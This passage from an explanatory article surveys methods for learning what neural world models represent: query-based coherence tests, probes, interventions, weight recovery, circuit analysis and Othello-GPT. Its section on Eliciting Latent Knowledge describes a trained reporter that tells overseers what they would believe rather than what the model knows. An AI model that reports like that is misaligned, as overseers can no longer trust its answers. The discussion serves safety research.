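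No sensible agent would choose some of those sequences, so He and colleagues also tested the models on better behaviour. They took a model from one point in an agent's training and used it to evaluate the same agent's behaviour at other points. Each model was most accurate about behaviour from the point in training it came from. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about the more skilful behaviour the agents learned later. Someone who queried an early model about a better way of acting could therefore fail to find out that it was better.

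This is a serious problem for what-if questions, because people usually ask them about things the agent didn't do. Testing the model on recordings of normal behaviour won't reveal the problem. If an agent takes its usual action 95% of the time and one alternative the other 5%, it will choose the alternative eight times in a row in only about four of every 100 billion eight-step runs. A person can ask the model about that sequence directly, but needs the real environment or a trusted simulator to check the answer.

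An agent's success is also weak evidence about these answers. MuZero normally steers its planning towards actions that the agent already favours. When He and colleagues removed this guidance from the search through the learned model, planning failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it partly worked, but much less well than the same search with the true dynamics. The guidance had kept the search in places where the model was more accurate.

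The study covers only one way of training a world model. He and colleagues suggest that models trained to predict observations might generalise better, because they learn from more detailed feedback. But video models have had related problems. In *Multiverse Mechanica*, Ness, Cannizzaro and colleagues (2026) cite studies in which generated gameplay looked plausible but often broke the game's rules, and others in which video predictors did well on familiar scenes but violated simple physics when conditions changed.

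### Answers that don't describe one world

A system can give plausible answers without any record of its environment. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because most columns still have space. It would therefore get a nearly perfect score on a test that checks only whether single moves are legal.

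Vafa and colleagues instead test whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, using the Myhill–Nerode idea that a state is a set of histories with the same possible continuations. Their compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state, such as two routes to the same street corner with the same destination, and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. Their distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states and checks whether the model correctly identifies the continuations that are possible after one but not the other.

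To score distinction, let $B$ be the set of shortest continuations that are really possible from the first state but not from the second. Let $B_m$ be the set of shortest continuations that the model accepts after the first history but not after the second. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{continuations in } B \text{ that the model also separates}}{\text{all continuations in } B},$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{continuations in } B_m \text{ that really separate the states}}{\text{all continuations in } B_m}.$$

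Low recall means the model misses real differences, and low precision means it draws false ones. Compression involves no real differences, so only precision applies. The random Connect Four program scores zero on distinction recall because it never separates two boards.

The researchers trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a series of directions such as "east" or "north". One network learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes with simulated traffic delays, and one from random wandering. The table compares their scores on the new tests with two older measures: how often the predicted next direction was legal, and how often a probe could read the current intersection from the activations.

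| Training routes | Legal next direction | Intersection read by probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The percentages are rounded, and no network was perfect. The network trained on shortest routes also found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips, yet it usually failed to treat two routes to the same corner as equivalent. Probing the network's internals didn't reveal this failure either. A probe can read the current location from a network whose answers still depend on the route taken to get there.

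The compression test is strict. For each pair of histories, the researchers drew 30 continuations that the model rated reasonably likely after the first history, and the pair failed if the model rejected any of them after the second. About half of the pairs would fail if 2.3% of continuations caused a disagreement, so the 0.50 scored by the network trained on random routes doesn't mean that half of its answers were inconsistent. The same network scored 100% when the test compared only the next direction.

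Vafa and colleagues tried to reconstruct the map behind each network's answers, because a wrong map would be more worrying than small, scattered mistakes. They generated 6,400 routes from each network and added a street only when the real streets could not explain a route. The map from the network trained on random routes contained impossible streets, including some that would have needed flyovers. For comparison, the researchers added errors to correct routes at the same rate. These routes produced a map much closer to the real one, which suggests that the network's errors were not just random.

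A street map predicts most of these networks' individual answers, but it would be an unfaithful explanation of them because it merges histories that the networks treat differently.

The inconsistency also affected performance when the researchers forced a network off its chosen route. At each turn, they sometimes replaced its direction with another legal one from which it could reach the destination. The table shows how often the network still produced a valid route.

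| Training routes | No detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

Vafa and colleagues attribute the failures to incoherent world models, but unfamiliar routes may explain part of them. After a detour, the route so far is often no longer a shortest route, so a network trained only on shortest routes has had few similar examples in training. The network trained on random routes had many indirect routes in its training data. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

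Tests on the board game Othello showed a similar contrast. One network was trained on championship games and another on computer-generated ones, and they scored about equally on the older measures. On the new tests, the championship network scored 0.00 for compression, 0.65 for distinction precision and 0.27 for recall, while the other scored 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00. When each of a network's moves had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random legal one, the championship network completed 5% of games legally and the other completed 97%. Skilled games cover a narrow range of positions, which may be why the network trained on them learned less about the rules.

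These tests use only the models' outputs, so querying can expose an incoherent world model if someone compares answers for the right pairs of histories. Vafa and colleagues used the real map and the rules of Othello to find histories that should be equivalent. Choosing the pairs is much harder when the true environment is unknown, because someone would have to guess which histories are equivalent.

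### Testing what a model learns next

A model that answers one kind of question coherently may not do so for another. Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits, but Newton's laws also explained the forces behind them and applied to other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network has made a similar step by giving it a small amount of new data and studying how it generalises.

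For a world with a finite number of states, their test works like this:

1. Assign each state a label of 0 or 1 at random.
2. Give the network a few histories with the labels of the states they lead to.
3. Have it predict the labels of other histories.
4. Repeat with many random labellings.

A network organised around the true states should give the same label to histories that lead to the same state, and should often give different labels to histories that lead to different states. If $\hat{m}_D(x)$ is the label it predicts for history $x$ after learning from data $D$, and $\phi(x)$ is the true state, the two scores are

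$$\text{R-IB} = \Pr[\hat{m}_D(x)=\hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')],$$
$$\text{D-IB} = \Pr[\hat{m}_D(x)\ne\hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x)\ne\phi(x')].$$

IB stands for inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others. R-IB measures whether the network respects states, and D-IB measures whether it distinguishes them. Both are needed because a network that gave every history the same label would have a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero.

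Vafa and colleagues applied a version of this test for continuous quantities to a transformer that had learned to predict planetary orbits. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Its predictions were poor, and the formula that best fitted them did not resemble Newton's law. The formula also changed with the data they used. They conclude that the network relied on separate rules of thumb for different tasks. In Othello, networks tended to generalise according to which moves were legal next, not the whole board.

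Further training changes a network's weights, so this test goes beyond querying. Giving a language model the same test through its prompt would count as querying. Further training can reveal differences that no query to the original model would. For example, Model B might learn different labels for three presses and for none, because it stores them as different states. A poor result is harder to interpret, because the original network may have lacked the right states or the further training may have failed to use them.

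### Questions about the whole environment

Some properties of an environment don't show up in any one sequence of events. For instance, whether an agent can reach one place from another depends on all the possible routes. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICML 2026) proposes WorldTest, a way to score answers to questions about such properties. An agent first explores an environment freely, with no reward and the option to reset it. It then faces a changed version with a goal it should be able to achieve if it has learned how the original works.

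Their benchmark, AutumnBench, contains 43 small grid worlds, including simulated plant growth and strategy games, with three tasks for each:

- **Filling in a hidden part.** The agent sees a partly covered sequence of events and picks the correct missing piece of the last frame from six options.
- **Detecting a change.** One of the rules changes while the agent is acting, and it has to say when. It gets partial credit for a late answer and none for an early one.
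- **Planning.** The agent has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement.

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five AI models: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B. The human score was higher than every model's in all 43 environments and on all three tasks. They describe the human scores as near-optimal, while the models frequently failed. More computation didn't reliably help. Average scores rose steadily from the cheapest model to the most expensive in 25 environments, but not in the other 18.

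However, the comparison favours the humans. Twenty people attempted each problem, and the researchers used the 80th-percentile score to represent an engaged person. If a task is marked right or wrong, five correct answers out of 20 are enough for a perfect human score. Each model had only one attempt. The result shows that some people could solve nearly all the problems, not that a typical person could. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

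The scores also combine several abilities. An agent may fail a planning task because it misunderstood the environment, or because it understood the environment correctly but planned badly. By design, WorldTest does not examine how an agent represents what it has learned. This allows the same test to be used for people and machines, but it makes such failures harder to diagnose.

AutumnBench also tests how well people and models choose their own questions, since they have to work out hidden rules by acting and watching the result. People used about 12.5% of their distinct actions on resets and another 12.5% on waiting. Every model used less than 7% on the two combined, and Claude never reset in 31 of the environments. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, as someone would when testing an idea by changing one thing at a time. Warrier and colleagues think this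 helped people learn the rules, but they did not test whether models would score higher if made to reset more often.

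## Different mechanisms behind the same answers

Models A and B both predict the three-press lamp perfectly, but A counts presses modulo 3 and B counts them modulo 6. Questioning can't reveal which is which. Suppose someone questions one of the models without knowing whether it is A or B. Their first question is the same in either case because they have seen no answers yet, and both models answer it the same way. Their second question depends only on that answer, so it is also the same, as are all later questions and answers. The record is therefore identical for both models, and any conclusion drawn from it about which modulus the model uses will be wrong for one of them.

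The argument also covers models that answer with probabilities, since both models are then equally likely to produce any given record. More queries wouldn't help, because A and B agree on all of them. Someone can still use queries to achieve the two weaker senses of understanding, predicting the answers and describing the lamp, but not to identify the mechanism. How much this matters depends on whether trained networks differ in this way, and on whether inspection would do any better.

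### One interface, many world models

*AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) gives the general theory. It starts from the practical problem of building a simulated environment to test an AI agent before release. The agent sees only the outcomes of its actions, like a brain in a vat that a computer feeds with signals, so it can't tell apart world models that produce the same outcomes. The designer can therefore choose any model that produces the right ones. Someone who queries a world model is in the same position as the agent.

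A world model adds hidden states $s$ to the actions $a$ and outcomes $y$ of the interface. In the form that Rosas and colleagues mostly use, called a transducer, the current state and action determine the chances of the next outcome and the next state:

$$p(y_{0:t}, s_{0:t+1} \mid a_{0:t}) = p(s_0)\prod_{\tau=0}^{t}\kappa(y_\tau, s_{\tau+1}\mid a_\tau, s_\tau).$$

Adding up the probabilities of all state sequences gives the interface. The sum no longer contains the states, and many different choices of $\kappa$ give the same sum. At least one world model always exists, because the state can be the whole history so far.

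A pack of cards shows how different two such models can be. A player can either deal the next card, seeing only whether it is red or black, or gather up all the cards and shuffle. One world model picks a complete order at each shuffle and then deals from it. Another stores only how many red cards $r$ and black cards $b$ it has dealt since the last shuffle, and makes the next card red with probability $(26-r)/(52-r-b)$. Both give every sequence of colours the same probability, so the player can't tell which model they are using. But the first model fixes the colour of the tenth card at the shuffle, while the second fixes it only when that card is dealt.

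The usual way to simplify a world model is bisimulation, which merges states that behave alike. Two states can merge if every action gives them the same chances of each outcome and of moving to each group of merged states. This turns Model B into Model A, as the splitting procedure did earlier. For the cards, it merges orders with the same pattern of colours, which reduces about $8\times10^{67}$ orders of a full pack to about 496 trillion patterns. It can't go further, because any two patterns differ at some card. The model that only counts has 729 states, which can't be merged either. So two models can have the same interface and very different numbers of states, even when neither can be simplified by merging.

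Rosas and colleagues show that this can't happen with predictive models, whose states contain no information about the future beyond what past actions and outcomes provide. The counts of red and black cards meet this condition, but the order of the pack doesn't. Merging states reduces every predictive world model with a given interface to the same smallest model, called the ε-transducer, apart from the names of its states. The ε-transducer's states are sets of histories, as in the Myhill–Nerode theorem, but with probabilities in place of fixed answers. For the cards, it is the model with 729 states, and for the lamp it is Model A, which L\* recovers from both A and B.

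The ε-transducer contains everything an observer could learn through the interface, but it isn't always the most compact model. Suppose a factory makes lamps that are either always lit or always dark, in equal numbers, and an observer receives one at random. A world model with two states can reproduce this by starting at random in either the "lit" or the "dark" state. The ε-transducer needs a third state for the time before the first look, when the observer can't know which lamp it is. The two-state model doesn't need this third state because its starting state already determines which lamp it is.

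A model can become smaller still if its probabilities may be negative. Rosas and colleagues call such models generalised transducers, which can always be reduced to the smallest possible number of states. But if three states have weights of 0.6, 0.6 and −0.2, nobody can use those weights to pick a state at random. The model gives the right probabilities for outcomes but no longer describes a world that moves from one state to the next, which is why the paper describes a trade-off between compactness and interpretability. A designer can choose which kind of model to build, but training a network for accurate predictions doesn't require any particular kind, and the predictions don't show which one resulted.

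### Two networks that draw the same skull

Differences like this occur in practice. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of one pixel and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's answers to all of these queries. Once we have seen that the two pictures match, querying the networks can tell us little more.

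The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by picking the ones they liked from 15 at a time. An evolutionary algorithm then made altered copies of the networks that generated the chosen pictures. The second network had the same arrangement of neurons but started with new random weights. The researchers trained it with gradient descent, the standard training method, to reproduce the first network's colours.

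Each neuron also produces one value per pixel, so the researchers could draw every neuron as a picture. In the evolved network, the left and right halves match from an early layer onwards, and different neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the halves match only at the output, after 12 layers of irregular patchwork. Varying one weight in the evolved network opens and closes the skull's mouth, and varying another makes it wink. In the trained network, varying a single weight only distorts the picture.

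Kumar and colleagues checked whether the patchwork would look more orderly in combinations of neurons than in single ones, and also changed many weights together in random directions. The contrast remained in both cases. The two networks are not exactly equivalent, though. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), which discusses a butterfly from the same collection, describes the trained copy's picture as "nearly identical". Someone who measured the colours precisely enough could therefore tell such networks apart, but a slightly wrong shade would not reveal that one network represents symmetry and the other doesn't.

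The difference matters if someone trains the networks further. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained both kinds of network on one region of a picture. Each round trained the networks towards a changed version, such as a skull with an open mouth, and then back to the original. After 30 rounds, the evolved networks still drew the rest of the picture well, while the trained networks' pictures had visibly deteriorated. This happened with all four changes that suited the evolved networks' structure. When the change was an arbitrary X painted on one side of the skull, both kinds of network did badly.

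Most of these changes came from adjusting a weight in the evolved network, which could have given that network an advantage. Lehman and Stanley therefore had an image-editing model produce two other versions of the skull, one with an open mouth and one with a smaller nose, and the evolved network again forgot less. They note that some edited pictures worked better than others.

Another of their experiments comes closer to the case of Models A and B. They added spare neurons to evolved networks, with outgoing connections so weak that the pictures stayed the same. The more neurons they added, the more the networks forgot during further training, which could not have been predicted from the original pictures.

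Networks that seem equivalent often agree only on the inputs people normally use. Lehman and Stanley point out that most networks trained to compute $|x|$ on a limited range don't continue the pattern outside it, whereas one built by hand around the symmetry does. A query outside the range would distinguish them. Kumar and colleagues looked for similar clues in GPT-3, a language model from 2020. In all three trials, it correctly counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers as 9 things, but counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals. They conclude that the model used different algorithms for the two sums. The evidence doesn't establish this, since a single algorithm that was sensitive to the words could give both answers. They also expect such clues to become rarer as models improve, even if the models' internals are no better organised.

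### Clocks, pizzas and output scores

Two networks can also give the same final answer but differ in the scores that produce it. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition, in this case adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 59. Hours on a clock add the same way, with 12 in place of 59. They concluded that different networks used different algorithms, although both algorithms place the numbers around a circle.

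The clock algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers, while the pizza algorithm finds the point halfway between them. On a clock face, the halfway points for 4 and 4, 3 and 5, and 2 and 6 all lie on the line from the centre to 4. These pairs all add up to 8, so the line identifies the sum.

Before answering, a network gives every possible answer $c$ a score and then picks the highest. For inputs $a$ and $b$, the two algorithms give

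$$\text{clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)),$$

where $w$ is the angle between consecutive numbers. On a clock face, $w$ is 30 degrees, and the correct answer gets these scores:

| Sum | Clock score for 8 | Pizza score for 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 + 5 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 2 + 6 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 + 7 | 1 | 0 |

Both algorithms answer 8 in the first three rows. In the last row, the two numbers are opposite each other, so the point halfway between them is the centre and the pizza algorithm gives every answer a score of 0. The trained pizza network largely avoids this problem by combining several circles on which the numbers are spaced differently. It got 32.8% of sums right when the researchers left it only one circle, and 91.4% with three.

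Final answers alone don't distinguish a good clock network from a good pizza network, but the scores do, because the correct answer's score depends more on the difference between the two inputs in the pizza network. Zhong and colleagues measured this by taking the spread of the correct answer's score among pairs with the same difference, averaging it over all differences, and dividing by the spread over all pairs. The result was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network. This test uses only outputs, and some form of it would also work with probabilities, because a lower score gives the correct answer a lower probability. A second test measures how the scores respond to small changes in the vectors that represent the two inputs, so it requires access to the internals.

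A pattern in the scores can rule out a proposed algorithm, but many mechanisms could produce the same pattern. The researchers found stronger evidence for the pizza algorithm by editing the network to isolate one circle at a time. The pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

In the later paper *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that there are two algorithms. They downloaded two of the original networks, one of each kind, grouped neurons that respond to the same spacing of numbers around the circle, and studied each group as a whole. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in such a group's inputs in the first layer after attention. Plotted in those dimensions, the inputs formed the same filled disc,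 whereas the clock algorithm should have put them on the edge of a circle.

Their theorem explains the disc. Suppose each neuron adds one wave that depends on $a$ to another that depends on $b$:

$$\cos(wa+\phi_L)+\cos(wb+\phi_R).$$

A group of neurons produces the pizza disc if its two shifts, $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$, are always equal, and a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut) if they vary independently. Under the theorem's assumptions, the group can't produce the clock's circle.

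*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds a common algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. Under the exact theorem, for instance, the remainders after division by 3 and by 4 determine a number from 0 to 11. If the remainders are 2 and 0, the number must be 8. In the networks, each group of neurons similarly gives higher scores to a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and the correct answer is the one that all the groups score highly.

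The measured scores still differ despite these findings. The researchers disagree about whether such a difference means there are two algorithms or two versions of one. The same question applies to Models A and B, because both count presses around a cycle. Someone who wants to know whether a network's state records odd and even counts will regard the models as different, but someone who only wants to know whether it counts may not.

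### When the answers reveal the weights

Some networks' answers do reveal their weights, which is the best reply to the argument against querying. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. The graph of such a network's output consists of flat pieces that meet at creases. A crease appears where a neuron switches on or off, so the crease's position contains information about that neuron's weights.

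David Rolnick and Konrad Kording, in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2020), proved that this is often enough to reconstruct a network from its outputs. Roughly, the method works as follows:

1. Vary the input along a straight line and find the points where the output's slope changes suddenly.
2. Explore around each of these points to find the direction of the crease. For a neuron in the first layer, the crease lies where $w\cdot x+b=0$, which gives its weights $w$ and bias $b$ up to a common factor.
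3. Follow the creases further. Those from the first layer stay straight, while those from later layers bend when they cross a crease from an earlier layer. The bends reveal how the neurons connect.
4. Repeat this for each layer in turn.

Reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change a ReLU network's outputs, and neither does doubling the weights into a neuron, along with its bias, and halving the weights out of it. The outputs therefore never fully determine the weights. In *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks* (2020), Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert proved that every architecture in which no layer is wider than the one before includes some networks for which these are the only ambiguities. Any network with the same architecture and outputs as one of these must have the same weights, apart from these two kinds of change.

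This doesn't hold for every ReLU network, even if someone can read its outputs perfectly. For example, these two expressions are equal for every number $x$:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-1)+1.$$

Both networks compute $|x|$. The network on the right has two neurons that switch at $x=-1$, but their creases cancel, so the output has no crease there.

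Where recovery works, it limits the original argument. Models A and B are equivalent for someone who can only press or wait and see "lit" or "dark". If both were suitable ReLU networks, someone who could enter half a press and read the score for "lit" to many decimal places, neither of which the lamp's interface allows, might well be able to tell them apart.

Recovering the weights requires choosing numerical inputs freely, getting very precise outputs and, in practice, knowing the type of network. Large models rarely meet these conditions. A language model accepts words from a fixed list, so a user can't change its input by a tiny amount to look for a crease. Many services return only text, and a video model returns rounded pixel values that may also depend on random noise. Most transformers also use smooth functions that produce no creases, and the weights in their attention layers can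 often be changed in many more ways without affecting the output. Even with a suitable network, small errors in the first layers would make later layers harder to recover, and a large model has billions of weights.

Even if the person succeeded, they would only have a copy of the network's weights, which they would still have to inspect to learn how the network works.

### Several explanations for one network

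Another reply is that inspection doesn't produce a unique explanation either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to try every candidate explanation. One network computed exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. That gives 18 connections, so there are only 262,144 ways to choose which ones to keep.

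Interpretability researchers often look for a circuit that reproduces a model's behaviour by itself, then work out what its neurons do. Méloux and colleagues found many circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they also found several ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, all consistent with the activations.

Researchers can also start with an algorithm and search the network for its intermediate values. XOR can be computed as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and each version requires different intermediate values. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms with interchange interventions, which swap activations between runs to check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Both algorithms passed perfectly, each at several places in the network.

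XOR has only four possible inputs, so these tests provided little evidence for ruling out explanations. Larger tasks might leave fewer explanations, but nobody can check every candidate in a large network. Stricter tests help somewhat. In another toy network, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* found several circuits that tied on tests of whether they were sufficient and necessary for the behaviour. Also testing the rest of the network narrowed these to one set of neurons, but different choices of connections between those neurons still tied.

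Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of tokens by copying from its earlier occurrence. The researchers used five selections of tokens, some with common tokens and others with rarer ones, and extracted three circuits from each model for each selection.

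The circuits looked different, and those for rare tokens were larger. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the extraction method picks one of many equally good circuits, and that the differences between them don't indicate different computations for copying rare and common tokens. Connections that appeared only in the circuit for one group of tokens also improved performance on the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Activations from runs with rare and common tokens were also interchangeable.

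To check that their tests could find a real difference, they trained six small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. They confirmed that the two rules used different parts of the network, and the tests detected this difference. In the main experiment, however, the tests could have missed differences in accuracy of less than about one to three percentage points, and they didn't examine individual features within a component.

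This answers only part of the objection from Méloux and colleagues. Several circuits can be partial views of one computation with some redundancy, but two algorithms with different intermediate values are competing explanations of what the network computes. The small XOR network had both multiple circuits and competing algorithms.

Inspection can still rule out explanations that querying can't. People who can see Model B's six states may disagree about the best description of its mechanism, but they can't mistake it for a machine with only three. They can also query the model, so any explanation they accept has to fit both the answers and the activations.

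### Asking a model what it knows

Another idea is to have the model report in ordinary language what its latent state contains. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu explained why this is difficult in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and uses a world model to predict what the security camera will show. A thief might take the diamond and put a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond still in place. The world model may have to represent the theft to predict the video correctly, but a person watching the video would not notice anything wrong.

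To find out what the model represents, developers could train a second network, called a reporter, to read the latent state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They would train it on cases where people know the answer, hoping that it learns to translate the relevant part of the latent state into words. But training might produce a reporter that predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. Both reporters would get a perfect score in training, because they give the same answers whenever people are right.

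Unlike Models A and B, the two reporters give different answers to some questions. After the theft, the first would answer "no" and the second "yes". But people don't know the right answers in these cases, so they can't use them to train or test a reporter. Giving people better tools for detecting tampering would let them check more cases, but a reporter could learn to predict what people with those tools would believe.

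Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered training methods meant to favour the translator, such as rewarding simpler reporters. Rewarding simplicity could fail if the model represents the world in terms very unlike human ones, because translating those terms might then be more complicated than predicting a person's beliefs. They wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, and they described a situation in which each proposal could fail, but they didn't show that training would usually produce the wrong reporter.

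Access to the internals doesn't distinguish the two reporters, because both can read the whole latent state. Developers would need evidence about how the reporter uses that state, beyond its answers to questions they can already check.

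## What probes and interventions show inside a world model

A probe can show that a model's activations contain a fact about the world, and editing the activations can show whether the model's answers depend on that fact. Activations can contain a fact that the answers don't depend on. For example, Model B's state contains whether the number of button presses is odd or even, so a probe could read this perfectly, but changing only that fact never changes what the model predicts about the lamp.

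### How to train and score a probe

A researcher builds a probe in four steps:

1. Run the model on many inputs and record its activations $z$ at a chosen layer.
2. Record the true value $y$ of some quantity for each input, usually from a simulator.
3. Train a small predictor to compute $y$ from $z$, leaving the model's own weights alone.
4. Score the predictor on runs that it didn't see in training. Splitting a single run between training and test data would make the score too high, because neighbouring frames are almost identical.

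The simplest probe is linear:

$$\hat{y} = w\cdot z + b.$$

The list of weights $w$ is the probe's direction, since moving the activations along it raises the probe's reading. For quantities such as position, the usual score is

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2},$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the average, so a perfect probe scores 1 and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

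Whether a linear probe works depends on how the model stores the information. If Model B has six neurons, one for each state, a linear probe can read "odd" by adding up the neurons for states 1, 3 and 5. If B stores its state as a single number from 0 to 5, no linear probe can read "odd", because the answer alternates as the number rises. A small neural network could, but a more powerful probe may also do some of the computation attributed to the model. If a network's activations were a list of past actions, a strong enough probe could count the presses itself, making it look as if the network kept a count.

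Researchers check a probe's result by training the same kind of probe on an untrained network, on the raw input or on shuffled labels. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a stricter comparison called a control task, in which the probe must learn arbitrary labels, such as a random category for each word. A probe that does nearly as well on arbitrary labels as on real ones may be memorising both.

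Probing video models requires controls specific to video. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) repeats its tests with the frames shuffled and with only one frame. On a benchmark of paired videos, the best probe of Meta's V-JEPA 2 scored 94% normally, 64% with shuffled frames and 22% with a single frame. Most of the score therefore depended on information spread over several frames, and a good part of it depended on their order.

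### Editing what a probe reads

To find out whether a model uses what a probe reads, a researcher can change the activations partway through a run and let the model finish its computation. For a linear probe, the edit is

$$z' = z + \alpha\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert},$$

where $\alpha$ sets its size. The best evidence is an output that changes in the way the edited fact requires. A change of any other kind is much weaker evidence.

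Moving Model B from state 1 to state 4 changes the count from odd to even but leaves every later prediction the same. Moving it from state 1 to state 2 also changes odd to even, but the lamp now lights after one more press instead of two, because this edit changes the remainder after division by 3 too. A researcher who checked only whether this second edit changed the output would wrongly conclude that the model relies on whether the count is odd or even. An edit can also push activations to values the network never normally produces, so the result may show only how the network breaks. Comparing the edit with random edits of the same size helps rule this out.

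### Othello-GPT

The best-known use of both probes and interventions is on a network that plays the board game Othello. In Othello, a legal move traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small version of the language model GPT to continue lists of moves. The network received only the names of the squares played, without the rules or any picture of the board.

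After Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million computer-generated games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because a copy trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves had an error rate of just 0.02%.

The researchers then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. The table gives the error rate at the best layer.

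| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on championship games | Trained on computer-generated games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probe was right about four times out of five, but that was not much better than its accuracy on an untrained network. Only the nonlinear probe gave strong evidence that training had produced a representation of the board.

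Li and colleagues changed the colour of a disc in that representation by adjusting the activations until the probe's output changed to the new colour. They repeated this at each later layer, because those layers also draw on unedited activations from earlier moves. They compared the network's highest-ranked moves with the legal moves on the edited board. Across 1,000 positions, the network made an average of 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves and missed legal ones. Without the edit, its moves averaged 2.68 errors when compared with the legal moves on the same edited boards.

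Another 1,000 tests used boards that legal play can't produce, and the errors were 0.06 with the edit and 2.59 without it. Kenneth Li points out in The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* that researchers can use edits to answer questions about boards that no sequence of moves leads to. Someone who only queries the network can't test it on these boards.

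The linear probes had done poorly because of what they were trained to read. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied the same network and found that linear probes could accurately read whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. To work out from this whether a disc is black or white, a probe has to combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is, which a linear function can't do. A probe's failure may therefore mean only that the researcher chose the wrong quantity.

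Researchers still disagree about what the network has learned. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 LessWrong post, argued that many of the network's neurons apply narrow rules, each for a particular arrangement of a few squares. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, defend the view that language models trained on Othello learn a model of the board. They trained seven language models, including GPT-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on the game and matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy without using labelled examples. The features were very similar across the models.

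These findings are compatible, because many narrow rules could together keep an accurate record of the board. Probes show that the record exists, while the claim about neurons concerns how the network updates it. The method of updating matters in unusual positions, where a general rule for changing colours would still work but a set of narrow rules might have gaps. The retraining test by Vafa and colleagues is evidence against a board model that the network uses for everything, because their Othello networks tended to generalise according to the next legal moves rather than the whole board.

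### Atari games inside IRIS and DIAMOND

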